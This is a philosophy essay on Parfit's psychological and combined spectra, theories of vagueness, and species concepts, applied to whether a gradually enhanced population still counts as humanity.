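Parfit extended Williams's short list of cases into a long range that he called the psychological spectrum. A surgeon has many switches, each of which slightly changes Parfit's character, removes a few of his memories, and adds a few of Napoleon's. The first switches might make him more bad-tempered and less upset by seeing people killed. If the surgeon flips them all, the resulting person has Napoleon's character and apparent memories and no psychological connection to Parfit. But no single switch seems able to make the difference between life and death, which suggests that Parfit would survive even if the surgeon flipped them all.

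In the physical spectrum, scientists replace some percentage of the cells in his brain and body with exact duplicates. At the far end, they destroy his body and build a replica from new matter. Here too, a few extra cells can hardly make the difference between life and death, so it seems he would survive as the replica. The psychological spectrum suggested that he could survive without his psychology, and this one suggests he could survive without his body. Someone could accept both conclusions and say that either kind of continuity is enough.

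The combined spectrum rules that out. Instead of duplicating Parfit's cells, the new cells make each case slightly more like Greta Garbo at thirty, in body and mind. At the far end, the scientists destroy Parfit and make a replica of Garbo, who has no connection to him. She is clearly not Parfit, yet neighboring cases still differ by only a few cells and a minor psychological change.

A lecture from the University of Notre Dame, *Psychological continuity, spectrum arguments, & the possibility of uploading*, sets out three possible replies to each spectrum: there is a sharp cut-off, there are cases in the middle with no definite answer, or the person survives every case. The last reply is tempting for the first two spectra, but it is not a serious option for the third, the combined spectrum. So the inference from "no small change would end him" to "he would survive all of them" fails there.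 The steps in the combined spectrum are as small as those in the other two, so the smallness of the steps isn't a good reason to accept the inference in those two or in Ana's case.

The spectra differ from Ana's century, though, because their cases are alternative operations that surgeons might perform on the same man, while Ana goes through her changes one after another and forms new links along the way. Suppose the surgeons instead turned Parfit into a copy of Garbo in a hundred sittings, changing 1 per cent of him each time. After each sitting, the patient would be strongly connected to the patient as he was just before it, and the brain would keep working throughout. If any cause of continuity is good enough, Parfit's theory implies that he would survive as a woman exactly like Garbo.

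Some readers will reject the theory for this reason. Others will accept it and say the same about Ana, but they are relying on the chain of links. The combined spectrum doesn't refute that theory, only the simpler argument that small changes can't add up to a death.

### Questions without answers

If Parfit doesn't survive every case in the combined spectrum, either there is a sharp line somewhere or, in some cases, the question of whether he survives has no answer. If there were a sharp line, replacing a few more cells would make the difference between survival and death. Nobody could find the line by performing the operations, because the patients' beliefs about who they were would depend on which cells they had received. Parfit finds it more believable that the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer in the middle of the spectrum than that there is such a line.

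He calls such questions empty. If he knew exactly which cells and psychological links would carry over, he would know everything about what would happen. "I will survive" and "someone partly like me will take my place" would be two descriptions of the same outcome. He thinks we already accept this about heaps, since most of us don't believe there is a hidden fact about whether nine grains make a heap.

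Parfit allows that if our minds depended on a soul that was either wholly present or absent, surgeons working along the spectrum might find a point at which all of the patient's psychology vanished at once. But we have good reason to think that psychology depends on the brain and can carry over to any degree.

Williams had already explained why this sort of answer is hard to accept about oneself. Observers may be content to hear that it is a borderline case whether A will be the person tortured, but it is not clear what A should do with that information. If you learn that someone will hurt one person in a group of five, you feel both fear and hope, because the victim will turn out either to be you or not to be you. In a borderline case, neither will ever turn out to be true. You can't sensibly expect a half-pain, and if you imagine what the torture will be like for you, you have already assumed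 that you will be the one tortured.

*The Combined Spectrum* (2023), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, gives a short argument that it can't be indeterminate whether I am some future person, Q. If it were, it would also be indeterminate whether I see the white room that Q sees. But it can't be indeterminate whether I see a white room.

A defender of Parfit should reject the claim about the white room. It is definite that someone sees the room and that it looks a certain way to her. It is indefinite only whether she is the person who asked the question, and this doesn't make the experience hazy. This seems a sufficient reply to the argument, but it leaves A without guidance on what to feel, so Williams's complaint remains. However, the fact that a claim is very hard to absorb emotionally is not much evidence against it.

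Others still believe that there must always be an answer, so they give up the belief that a person is nothing more than a body and a mind. Pomona College's notes, *Parfit's combined spectrum*, attribute this move to Swinburne, who argued in 1974 for an indivisible soul. Such a soul would guarantee a definite answer for every year of Ana's century, but she would have no way of finding it out, as Weir pointed out about further facts generally.

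### A hidden line, or many possible lines

Philosophers have developed several general theories of vagueness, each of which can be applied to Ana's middle years. Suppose she is clearly human until about year 30 and clearly not human after about year 70. What should we say about year 50? Those who think Ana herself does not last the century can ask the same question about "is Ana". Graff (1997) points out in *The Phenomena of Vagueness* that rejecting the tolerance premise isn't enough to solve the paradox. We also want to know what is true in the middle and why the premise looked so plausible.

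Epistemicists think there is a sharp line that nobody can find. Perhaps the woman of year 47 is human and the woman of year 48 is not. Wright (1995), a critic of the view, describes it in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* as holding that the distinctions we think of as blurred are "completely sharp" and that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. According to Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, the way people use a word fixes where its line falls, but usage is far too complicated for anyone to work out the line from it.

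He also explains why we can't find the line by looking at cases. Inexact knowledge needs a margin for error. We can know that the woman of one year is human only if the woman one upgrade later is human too. Otherwise we would be right only by luck, since we can't reliably tell such similar cases apart. So nobody could know that the woman of year 47 was human, even though she was.

This theory keeps ordinary logic, and every statement about Ana is either true or false. But it is hard to believe that people who have never thought about cognitive upgrades have drawn a line between years 47 and 48. The philosopher Diana Raffman objects that the theory's lines are unknowable, and are fixed by an unknowable function of unknowable patterns of use. Williamson (1996), in *What makes it a heap?*, argues that much of the resistance to the theory comes from the assumption that truths must be accessible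 to us, which he rejects.

A sharp line is even harder to accept when survival depends on it. The University of Notre Dame lecture objects that we would then have to care enormously about which of two almost identical operations we had, and that such concern could never be rational. An epistemicist could reply that the line marks only where the words "same person" stop applying, and that nothing we care about changes there, but this amounts to agreeing with Parfit that identity is not what matters.

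Supervaluationists think nobody has settled where the line is. Fine's *Vagueness Truth Logic* describes vagueness, very roughly, as "deficiency of meaning". The way we use "human" rules out drawing the line at year 5 or year 95 but allows many places in between. On this theory, a statement is true if it comes out true wherever we draw the line within the permitted range. So it is true that the woman of year 20 is human, but neither true nor false that the woman of year 50 is.

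It is true, however, that the woman of year 50 is either human or not, because that holds wherever the line is drawn. For the same reason, it is true that some year is the last human one, although we cannot truly say of any particular year that it is the last. The tolerance premise is therefore false even though none of the hundred steps is false. This is peculiar, but supervaluationists deny that it brings back the sharp line, because a sharp line would have to be in some particular place. Rosanna Keefe, who defends the theory, accepts the peculiarity because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals.

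The start of the permitted range is also a problem. If the range begins exactly at year 31, we have replaced one suspiciously sharp line with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness makes the general point that "borderline" itself behaves like a vague word and can generate its own sorites arguments.

### Degrees of truth

On another approach, "the woman of this year is human" gradually becomes less true. Dorothy Edgington's version uses "verities", degrees of closeness to clear truth that run from 0 to 1 and follow the rules of probability. Keefe (2021) describes and criticises this version in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*.

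Suppose, for simplicity, that the verity of "she is human" is 1 in year 0 and falls by 0.01 with each yearly upgrade, reaching 0 in year 100. We can state each step of the sorites argument as a denial that she is human one year and not human the next. Each denial has a verity of 0.99, because it falls short of clear truth by the 0.01 that "she is human" loses that year.

Ernest Adams proved a result about probability that Edgington applies to verities. In a valid argument, the conclusion's shortfall cannot be greater than the sum of the premises' shortfalls. The first premise, that Ana is human in year 0, has no shortfall, so we need to add up only the shortfalls of the steps.

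| Steps used | Largest possible shortfall | Lowest possible verity of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0 |

So the argument can be valid, and every premise almost clearly true, while the conclusion has no support. Taking two or three steps seems harmless because so few steps add little doubt. Keefe compares the argument to a book whose careful author admits in the preface that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The author is confident of each sentence, but small doubts about thousands of sentences add up to a large doubt about the whole book.

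The sum is only an upper limit on how far the conclusion's verity can fall below 1. In this example, we assumed that it falls all the way to 0. We could also take each step to mean that if we decide to count this year's woman as definitely human, next year's is human to degree 0.99. The values then multiply, and after a hundred steps the conclusion has a verity of about 0.37, still far too low to rely on.

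Edgington's probabilistic rules have an advantage over simpler degree theories, in which "A and B" is as true as the less true of its two parts. On a simpler theory, "the woman of year 50 isn't human, but the woman of year 51 is" would be 0.49 true. That is far too high for a claim that gets the direction of the change wrong, and under Edgington's rules its value is 0.

But her theory has trouble with the short version of the paradox, which replaces the hundred steps with the general premise that anyone one upgrade beyond a human is also human. This premise has a verity of 0, since it combines all hundred steps, yet it seems about as plausible as any of them. We believe both the premise and the individual steps because one upgrade seems too small to matter. As Keefe points out, we don't come to believe the premise by checking each case. If the premise is clearly false, we can't explain its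 appeal by saying it is nearly true.

Nick Smith has a substitute for tolerance that fits degree theories well. As J. Robert G. Williams (2011) summarises it, when two cases are very similar in the relevant respects, statements applying the word to them are very similar in truth. This is much weaker than requiring the statements to be equally true, and it does not lead to the absurd conclusion.

Decock and Douven (2017) note that Edgington does not say where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities, and they try to fill the gap by looking at how our concepts relate to one another. *Verities, the sorites, and Theseus' ship* (Douven 2017) applies Edgington's account to the ship whose owners gradually replace its planks, so the approach can cover identity as well as words like "human". On this account, a verity of 0.5 for "the woman of year 50 is Ana" means that the claim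 is halfway between clearly true and clearly false. It doesn't mean that half of Ana would feel the woman's pain, an idea that Parfit and Williams agree is hard to make sense of.

### Moving lines, and no humans at all

Contextualists look at how someone's judgements change as they go along a series. A historian in Ana's city might examine the records year by year, saying "human" each time. At some point, perhaps year 58, she has to switch to "not human". Raffman suggested that the switch changes how she is disposed to use the word, so if she looks back at year 57, she now calls that "not human" too. She therefore never treats two neighbouring years differently at the same time. Tolerance could seem true because we treat neighbours alike whenever we consider them together.

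Delia Graff Fara, who wrote her 1997 thesis as Delia Graff, agreed with the epistemicists that there is a sharp line but thought that it moves with our interests. If you are choosing a cherry tree for your yard, distinguishing two trees of almost the same height is rarely worth the effort, so for your purposes either both are tall or neither is, and the line never falls between the two you are comparing. In Ana's city, people who compare each year's residents only with last year's might never come across a line, while someone who compares each year's residents with photographs from year 0 could find one quite soon.

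On a contextualist view, the woman of year 50 may count as human in one conversation and not in another, without anyone being mistaken. The main objection is that the paradox concerns the series itself. The hundred steps would be just as plausible if no historian ever worked through them, so facts about how people change their minds may explain why we fall for the argument without showing what is wrong with it.

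In later work Raffman distinguishes boundaries from permissible stopping places. Going down from age 90 to 50, you may stop calling people old at 70, 67 or 65, and someone who stops elsewhere can't accuse you of a mistake. But you have to stop somewhere, because anyone who calls a 50-year-old old just because she called a 51-year-old old is misusing the word. Similarly, there may be many years at which we could reasonably stop calling Ana human, but no particular year at which we have to. Critics object that this makes truth relative to an arbitrary choice even when every detail of the context is fixed.

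The most drastic response is to accept the paradox. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler argued that words such as "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. If "human" is like that, Ana was never human, so there was no year in which she stopped being human. Unger and Wheeler must accept sorites arguments in one direction only, because accepting them in both would imply both that everything is a heap and that nothing is.

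This response is hard to believe because people use these words successfully every day. It would also be an odd defense of Ana's city, because if nobody is human, the law against AI succession has no humanity to protect and can't forbid the second city from putting artificial minds in charge either.

### Three claims about lines

When people say there is no line between human and posthuman, they may mean that no line exists, that nobody can know where it is, or that it isn't worth drawing one. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. Williamson thinks a line exists but nobody can know where it is. Parfit thinks there is no line in the middle of the combined spectrum. Neither view settles whether we should draw one.

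The argument from small steps depends on a stronger claim than any of these, namely that every step preserves the answer we started with. The absence of a known or natural line doesn't guarantee that. Small steps can take us from red to orange, for example, even though there is no natural line between them. For "is Ana", Parfit's theory of continuity gives a separate reason to think that the answer stays the same. For "is human", we have only the tolerance premise so far, and almost every theory of vagueness rejects it. The woman of year 100 may still be human, but we can't prove it by counting small steps.

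Whether a line is worth drawing depends on what we want it for. Parfit points out that we could settle the argument about heaps by deciding that ten grains make a heap and nine don't. We could also pick a point in the combined spectrum and say that the patient survives up to that point. But because the point is arbitrary, it would be irrational to regard an operation just before it as being as good as ordinary survival and one just after it as being as bad as death. Williams similarly argues that lawyers who have to decide who owns some property after a bewildering series of changes can do so on reasonable grounds, but that no decision about what to call someone could give A a reason to stop fearing the torture.

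So Ana can't find out how much to fear or hope for year 100 by choosing a year in which she will officially stop being Ana. The dieter, however, has a good reason to choose a number of chocolates, because if she doesn't, she will probably finish the box. Two or four would do just as well as three, since no fact about nutrition makes the third chocolate the fattening one.

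## When a changing population still counts as humanity

Ana's story is about people who live through all the changes themselves. But the law in her city concerns humanity, and a population can change completely while none of its members changes very much. Premise 3 of the argument from small steps therefore needs its own assessment. The premise is that a population in which no step ends humanity is still humanity. For simplicity, suppose the city contains the whole human species, so nobody outside it can carry humanity on.

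### Three routes

On the upgrade route, living people like Ana and her neighbours change, and each has reason to ask whether she will still exist at the end. If Parfit is right that an unbroken chain of strong links is enough, they could all survive the century. That would not settle whether the million survivors were humanity.

On the birth route, parents select or edit embryos, so each generation starts life slightly more enhanced than the one before, though adults change no more during their lives than we do. Suppose each generation's average score on an ability test is half a standard deviation higher than its parents' average, which is 7.5 points on the usual IQ scale. After ten generations, or about 250 years, the average child scores 75 points above the original average. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in 3.5 million in the original population scored at least that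 high.

Parts of this route already exist. By 2025, companies in the United States were selling tests that rank IVF embryos by predicted risk of disease and, in some cases, by predicted intelligence. Embryo editing is less established. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

On the growth route, an enhanced minority grows faster than the rest of the population. Suppose 1 per cent of the city's residents are enhanced and pass their enhancements on to their children. Their number grows by 2 per cent a year, while the number of unenhanced residents stays constant.

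| Year | Enhanced | Unenhanced | Enhanced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 72,000 | 990,000 | 7% |
| 200 | 525,000 | 990,000 | 35% |
| 232 | 989,000 | 990,000 | 50% |
| 300 | 3.8 million | 990,000 | 79% |
| 400 | 27.5 million | 990,000 | 97% |

In year 400 there are as many ordinary humans as at the start, but their share of residents has fallen from nearly all to one in thirty. The Conversation's *Cyborgs v holdout humans* describes a roughly similar future as the most likely in the long run. The most enhanced people become one or more posthuman species, "generation by generation (or upgrade after upgrade)", and those who refused enhancement declare themselves the "real humans".

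Only the upgrade route raises a question about personal survival. People on the birth route grow up, keep their character about as well as we keep ours, and die. The same is true of everyone on the growth route, unless some people join the minority by taking upgrades as adults. Proving that Ana survives all her upgrades would therefore show nothing about the other two routes, which could still make the city just as posthuman.

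In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest. The Great Sphinx of Giza lasts because its stone lasts, but a forest lasts only if new trees replace those that die, and humanity likewise depends on new people. The comparison also shows a difficulty with the birth route. If each generation of oaks were slightly more like pines than the last, there would always be a forest on the hill. It would eventually stop being an oak forest, though, and it is less clear whether it would still be the same forest.

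### Species as lineages

If humanity is the species *Homo sapiens*, when it ends depends on what a species is, and biologists disagree about that. Oderberg (2014), in *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?*, mentions a count of more than twenty definitions in current debate. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, finds three common elements: shared ancestry, similar genomes and the potential to interbreed.

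If we judge by genomes and interbreeding, whether the population still counts as humanity depends on how the upgrades work. Suppose the clinic uses only drugs and implants, and gives every baby the current set before birth. The residents' genes stay the same, so a baby born without the upgrades in year 100 would be an ordinary human baby. By these two standards the species has not changed, even though every adult in the city is far more capable than any earlier human. If people are instead born with altered genomes, those from a distant generation might be unable to have children with people from year 0.

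Even that might not make them a different species. *Ensatina* salamanders in California form a ring species, in which neighbouring populations can interbreed but some of the most extreme varieties cannot. The birth route could produce the same pattern over time, with every generation able to have children with the next but the first unable to have children with the last.

Ancestry gives a different kind of test. In 1974 the biologist Michael Ghiselin argued that a species is an individual with a beginning and an end, rather than a class of similar things like gold atoms, and the philosopher David Hull developed the idea. On their view, an organism belongs to its species roughly as a cell belongs to a body, by being part of the same continuing thing, and resemblance doesn't decide membership. Hull thought that if creatures exactly like an extinct pterodactyl evolved from other ancestors, they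 would be a new species.

This clearly separates Ana's city from a city of artificial minds. An AI could not belong to *Homo sapiens*, even if it thought like a human, because it does not descend from humans by reproduction. Ana's great-grandchildren do belong to our lineage, however strange they are. But we still need to know when a lineage becomes a new species.

Cladists, who classify organisms by the branches of the evolutionary tree, draw species boundaries where a lineage splits. In their view, a lineage that changes without splitting can remain one species, so the upgrade route and the birth route could go on forever without ending *Homo sapiens*. The growth route would split the lineage if the enhanced stopped having children with everyone else.

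The German entomologist Willi Hennig held that when a species splits, the old species ends and both branches are new. On this view, if enhanced people became a separate species, unenhanced people would stop being *Homo sapiens* even though they hadn't changed. Parfit's no-branching clause has a similar consequence for persons, because it makes someone's survival depend on whether anyone else is also psychologically continuous with them.

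Palaeontologists sometimes divide a single unbranched lineage into several species because its later members look so different from its earlier ones. A species that ends by changing into another, with no break in descent, undergoes phyletic extinction. Torres includes this among at least six types of human extinction, three more of which appear in an essay for Salon (2023). Terminal extinction happens if our species disappears forever, and final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if it leaves successors who lack some attribute or capacity that they ought to have.

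Suppose that by year 300 the city's residents are a new species. *Homo sapiens* has then undergone phyletic extinction and, if it never reappears, terminal extinction too. It has not undergone final extinction, because the residents are its successors. Whether this is a normative extinction depends on whether they have lost something important. So two people who both say they oppose human extinction might disagree about whether the city should continue.

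In another biological sense, the residents can never stop being human. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, and a short note in Inference explains that a creature permanently belongs to every clade from which it arose. We are still apes, primates and vertebrates, and our descendants will likewise always belong to the human clade. But we learn very little about them from this. Everyone in the city is also still a vertebrate, which would hardly reassure someone worried about the end of humanity.

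Inverse's *Transhumanism Doesn't Threaten Homo Sapiens, Just How We Understand Evolution* describes a view in which species membership depends on shared properties as well as ancestry. On this view, a population descended from us would no longer be *Homo sapiens* if it had changed too much and could no longer reproduce with ordinary humans.

### A line with no first human

Humans evolved from a different kind of creature through a long series of small changes. Richard Dawkins imagines a woman on a beach holding the hand of her mother, who holds her own mother's hand, and so on along the shore. After about 480 kilometres and 500,000 generations, the line reaches someone who looks rather like a chimpanzee. In *The Magic of Reality*, Dawkins says that every creature in such a line belonged to the same species as its parents, so there was never a first human. The Marginalian's *Why There Was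 No First Human* (2014) covers an explanation by PBS's Joe Hanson inspired by the book.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, drawing on David Sanford, turns this kind of case into a paradox about mammals:

1. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother.
2. There have been only finitely many mammals.
3. But if there has been even one mammal, then her mother was a mammal, and so was her grandmother, and so on without end.
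4. So there have never been any mammals.

*Infinity and vagueness* (Sanford 1975) gives the argument a general form, which can be illustrated with the relation "is a mammal ancestor of". Some creatures have mammal ancestors. No creature can be both the ancestor and the descendant of another, and an ancestor of my ancestor is also my ancestor, so the line never loops back on itself. If every mammal ancestor also had a mammal ancestor, the line would be infinite. Since it isn't, at least one of these claims must be false.

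Sanford answers that a claim like "every mammal ancestor has a mammal ancestor" can fail to be true even though nobody can give a clear counterexample. When a word is vague, a finite series of things it describes need not have a definite first member, so we can believe in mammals without looking for the first one.

*There Must Have Been a First Generation* (2019) argues, against Dawkins and Dennett, that there was a first generation of humans. Epistemicists and supervaluationists would agree that some generation was first, though only epistemicists would think there is a fact about which one.

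We can see the problem for Ana's city without settling this dispute. Everyone in it agrees that the creature at the far end of the beach was not human and that we are. If humanity could begin without a first generation we can identify, it could end in the same way.

Premise 3 is trivial if read strictly, because humanity can't have ended if no step ended it. The hard part is showing that no step did. Close resemblance, overlap and descent from one year to the next can't show this, because every generation on the beach had all three. Anyone who thinks the city is still humanity in year 100 needs to say what makes a population humanity and show that the city still has it.

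### Whether a superhuman species is possible

Oderberg thinks the city would still be human, however quickly its people were enhanced. He argues that no amount of enhancement could turn us into a new and superior species.

His argument depends on classifying organisms by their form, which includes appearance, structure and characteristic ways of functioning. He thinks ancestry is irrelevant to this classification. Physicists can trace the origin of hydrogen to a few minutes after the Big Bang, but we classify it by what it is like now, and he sees no reason to treat organisms differently. He thinks genes matter only because of what they do. If Tom and Jerry turned out to have identical genes, Tom would still be a cat and Jerry a mouse.

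Following Aristotle, Oderberg says that humans have the form of a rational animal. Being rational means having the capacity for abstract thought, and he thinks language and most of our other distinctive abilities follow from it. Being an animal means having a living body that feeds, maintains itself, reproduces and senses its surroundings. He counts anything with both features as human, whatever it looks like.

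John Locke thought that a rational parrot would be a person but not a man. Oderberg replies that it would be a human being who looked like a parrot. He then imagines Glog, an alien with three heads full of liquid hydrogen, twelve tentacles and a spherical clay body. If Glog is rational, it will have plans, worry about its life and wonder what we are like. Communication might be extremely difficult, but Oderberg sees no reason it should be impossible in principle. He concludes that Glog is one of us, though of a different variety, much as Great Danes and Chihuahuas are both dogs.

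If Glog is human, Ana's descendants should be an easy case. They are cleverer than we are, so in a sense they have more rationality, and they are stronger and live longer, so they have more animality. But according to an old Aristotelian maxim, differences of degree never change the species. A being superior to us and different in kind would have to lose its animality and become a pure spirit, like an angel, or lose both animality and rationality and be God. Technology can't do either. Uploads would also remain human, because they would need some sort of body to perceive and act.

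The evolution of abstract thought casts doubt on the maxim. Our ancestors at the far end of Dawkins's beach had no abstract thought. If it developed gradually between them and us, then differences of degree did eventually turn one kind of animal into another. Oderberg could reply that a creature either has the capacity for abstract thought or lacks it, however well it uses it. But he would then have to accept that some mother on the beach lacked the capacity and her daughter had it, which is possible but not what we would expect from evolution.

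Oderberg's own description of God also suggests that minds can differ in more than degree. God does not draw inferences, because an omniscient being already knows how everything is connected. Suppose a few of Ana's later upgrades let her grasp the answers to most questions directly, without reasoning. She would be far from omniscient, and Oderberg would surely still call her rational, but it is not obvious that her mind would differ from ours only in degree.

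His definition is also too broad to distinguish the city from one run by AI. Glog counts as human under it despite sharing no ancestors with us. An artificial mind capable of abstract thought, with a robot body that sensed the world and maintained itself, would seem to have a strong claim to being human too. If so, the second city could give its AIs suitable bodies and put them in charge without replacing humanity.

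### Extinction by enhancement

Rueda reaches the opposite conclusion about new species because he uses ancestry, genomes and interbreeding to define species. Gene-editing tools can delete, replace and insert genes, including genes from other animals. If parents pass these changes on, the changes can accumulate until the descendants' genomes differ greatly from ours. Eventually a human and a posthuman might be unable to have viable children together. Rueda treats this as the point where the two groups diverge, and he expects the process to take a very long time.

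He therefore counts enhancement as a possible cause of human extinction, alongside asteroids and pandemics. It would be an unusual extinction because people might want it to happen. On the birth route, the last people who clearly belonged to *Homo sapiens* might also die of old age, survived by their great-grandchildren.

Rueda starts with Julian Savulescu's principle that parents who are going to have a child should choose the one with the best prospects of a good life. He then extends it to humanity as a whole, so that if posthuman lives would be much better than human ones, humanity should aim to have posthuman descendants. If each posthuman had twice the well-being of a human, a posthuman population slightly more than half the size of ours would have more well-being in total. A strict utilitarian might then conclude that we have a duty to let our own species end.

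Rueda rejects this conclusion for three reasons. First, many people would refuse to take part, so two populations would probably live side by side, and one might dominate the other. Second, earlier generations would sacrifice a great deal for a future that might never arrive, since an asteroid could hit before the work was finished. Third, posthumans might not value what we had planned for them. They might even be dissatisfied with their own lives and plan for a better species to replace them.

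These are good objections to a programme for creating posthumans, but Ana's city has no such programme. Its residents want better memories and healthier children, and a new species is at most a side effect. Rueda discusses people who take this attitude and notes that it is hard to maintain if we care about the distant future, because then the foreseeable long-run effects count too.

Restricting people to moderate enhancements does not solve the problem. Rueda admits that these too might "surreptitiously accelerate" our conversion into another species, and leaves the difficulty for later work. His objections about the drawbacks of transition may be weaker when the change is slow and everybody takes part, as in Ana's city. They apply much more directly to the growth route, where there are two populations.

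### What the word "humanity" covers

People who worry about the end of humanity often worry about more than the species dying out. Finneron-Burns describes three cases in which the obvious definition of humanity, all living members of *Homo sapiens*, seems inadequate. In the first, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a worldwide tyranny. The species still exists in all three cases, but she expects many people to think that humanity has been lost.

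Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". He says that if we changed ourselves so much that we could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Toby Ord uses "humanity" to mean human beings because they are the only creatures that we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we gave rise to new kinds of moral agents, he would include them too.

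Johann Frick lists what he finds special about humanity, including complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. He does not offer a definition. He imagines people who continue to exist as separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware of any before it. He thinks the human species survives in this story but that much of what we mean by "humanity" does not.

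Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she includes the bodies because it may matter to us that our own kind reasons, has culture and flourishes, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe.

The table shows how these views apply to Ana's city in year 50 and in year 100, to a city whose residents have all uploaded their minds to computers, and to the AIs in the second city, which have no human ancestors. It also includes Oderberg's view and the cladists' view that a species lasts until its lineage splits or dies out. Finneron-Burns answers the questions about uploads and AI herself, but most of the other entries apply a view to a case its author did not discuss.

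| View of humanity | Ana's city, year 50 | Ana's city, year 100 | City of uploads | AI with no human ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it originated on Earth |
| Ord | Yes | Yes, if they respond to moral reasons | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Frick | Yes | Yes, if they keep a sense of history | Probably, on the same condition | Doubtful |
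| Finneron-Burns | Probably | Depends on their bodies | No | No |
| Oderberg | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they have working bodies | Perhaps, if they have working bodies |
| Unsplit lineage | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |

The views largely agree about year 50, even though Ana has only about 8 per cent of her original links by then. None of them depends on how much the residents resemble their earlier selves. They disagree mostly about the other columns.

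The argument from small steps works only if Ana's city counts as humanity in year 100 and the AIs in the second city do not. Bostrom's definition counts both as humanity because it includes intelligent machines built on Earth. Under that definition, the second city has not replaced humanity, so a ban on replacing humanity would allow what it was mainly meant to prevent. Ord's definition has the same problem if the machines respond to moral reasons.

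Finneron-Burns's definition excludes the AIs, but it may also exclude Ana's city. The residents of year 100 still have human bodies if the upgrades are drugs and training, but probably not if surgeons have replaced most of each body with artificial parts. She also excludes other intelligent species from humanity, so on the birth route we would again need to know whether the residents are still *Homo sapiens*. She mentions in a footnote that we might evolve into another species of the genus *Homo*. She presumes that most researchers on existential risk would not regard this as the end of humanity, but she does not discuss what her own definition implies about it.

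Her requirement of flourishing is harder to accept. If a tyrant made everyone miserable for two centuries and then fell, it would seem more natural to say that humanity had survived in a terrible state than that it had gone extinct and come back. Finneron-Burns herself distinguishes what makes something humanity from what makes humanity valuable, and flourishing seems to be part of what makes it valuable.

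Frick's sense of history looks more promising because it could explain why slow change is different. The people of year 100 learned from parents and teachers who learned from people of year 50, so they might see the founders as their ancestors and want to continue their work. But an AI trained on human writing could know far more about the founders than Ana does. If we say the history is hers and not the AI's, the reason may be only that she descends from them or was there. If knowing and caring about the past is enough, the AI could qualify too.

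The lineage view gives the answers the argument needs, but it would give them whatever the residents were like. If the virus that destroys reason also affected everyone's children, and their descendants lived like cattle for a million years without the lineage splitting, the view would still count them as the same species. Someone who hopes humanity survives presumably hopes for more than an unbroken lineage.

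### The comparison with nations

Parfit claims that there is no further fact about whether England was the same nation after the conquest of 1066. That claim is easier to extend to humanity than to Ana. Williams's stories are disturbing because someone is waiting to find out whether he will feel the pain, but humanity is not a single person who could wonder what it will feel. Each resident can ask what will happen to her, her children and the things she cares about, and we could answer all of those questions without deciding whether the city's population in year 100 is still humanity.

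Once we know who descended from whom and which genes, abilities, values and institutions lasted, there may be nothing left to discover. But this does not make every dispute about humanity a dispute about words. One way to test whether a dispute is only about words is to forbid the disputed word and see whether the disagreement disappears. Suppose two historians agree on every detail of a conquest but disagree about whether the conquered nation survived it. If they want nothing to depend on the answer, they have little left to argue about once they can't say "same nation".

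Bostrom and Finneron-Burns would still disagree if they stopped using the word "humanity". Finneron-Burns thinks that intelligent life continuing without any humans is no better than human extinction, while Bostrom thinks our biological species is not what we have reason to value. By contrast, suppose two residents both want reason, art and kindness to last, don't mind what happens to human bodies, and agree about what the city has kept. If they argue about whether humanity ended in year 60 or year 80, they disagree only about how to use the word.

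Oderberg gives a reason to think it matters whether posthumans belong to our species. If they were a different species and tried to dominate everyone else, the conflict would resemble a foreign invasion, which tends to unite the people under attack. If they were human, it would be a civil war, and he thinks civil wars are usually bloodier and leave deeper scars. This could matter a great deal on the growth route. But Oderberg accepts that people can be wrong about who is human, and that the psychological effects depend on whether they recognise one another as human. A war between neighbours who do so would presumably be just as traumatic even if one side was not human under some theory of species.

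People have also settled such questions about real nations when something depended on the answer. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over its seat at the United Nations. When Yugoslavia broke up soon after, Serbia and Montenegro claimed to be the same state under the same name, but the United Nations refused to let them keep the old seat, and they joined as a new member in 2000. In both cases, diplomats knew which territory and people each country had kept, but they still had to decide who should have the seat.

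## Whether the slow route makes the outcome acceptable

The founders of Ana's city might agree that its residents in year 100 will still be humanity but wish the city would stop sooner, because calling the residents humanity does not settle whether the change is worth having. Many people would find a slow change easier to accept, since nobody dies of it and everyone can refuse the next upgrade. The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks we should resist the result however slowly it arrives.

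### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Agar approves of moderate enhancement. Blackford explains in *Destiny and Desire* (2021) that Agar uses famous people to show where radical enhancement begins. It would give someone an intellect dramatically beyond Albert Einstein's, the ability to sprint far faster than Usain Bolt, or a much longer life than Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122.

Agar objects that many of the things we care about most depend on our having roughly human abilities. *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (Agar, 2014) gives two examples: we read Jane Austen for what she tells us about human beings, and we love our families in distinctively human ways. A reader who could predict everything Elizabeth Bennet was going to do might stop reading after a chapter.

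Agar says that there is nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee. But given what he values, it would be a mistake for him to become a chimpanzee, and he thinks it would be a mistake for most of us to become posthuman. Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, discusses another of Agar's examples, the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with emotionless "pod people" who are satisfied with their lives and glad to be rid of their emotions. Agar thinks a human would be wrong to become one, even if she knew that she would be glad afterwards.

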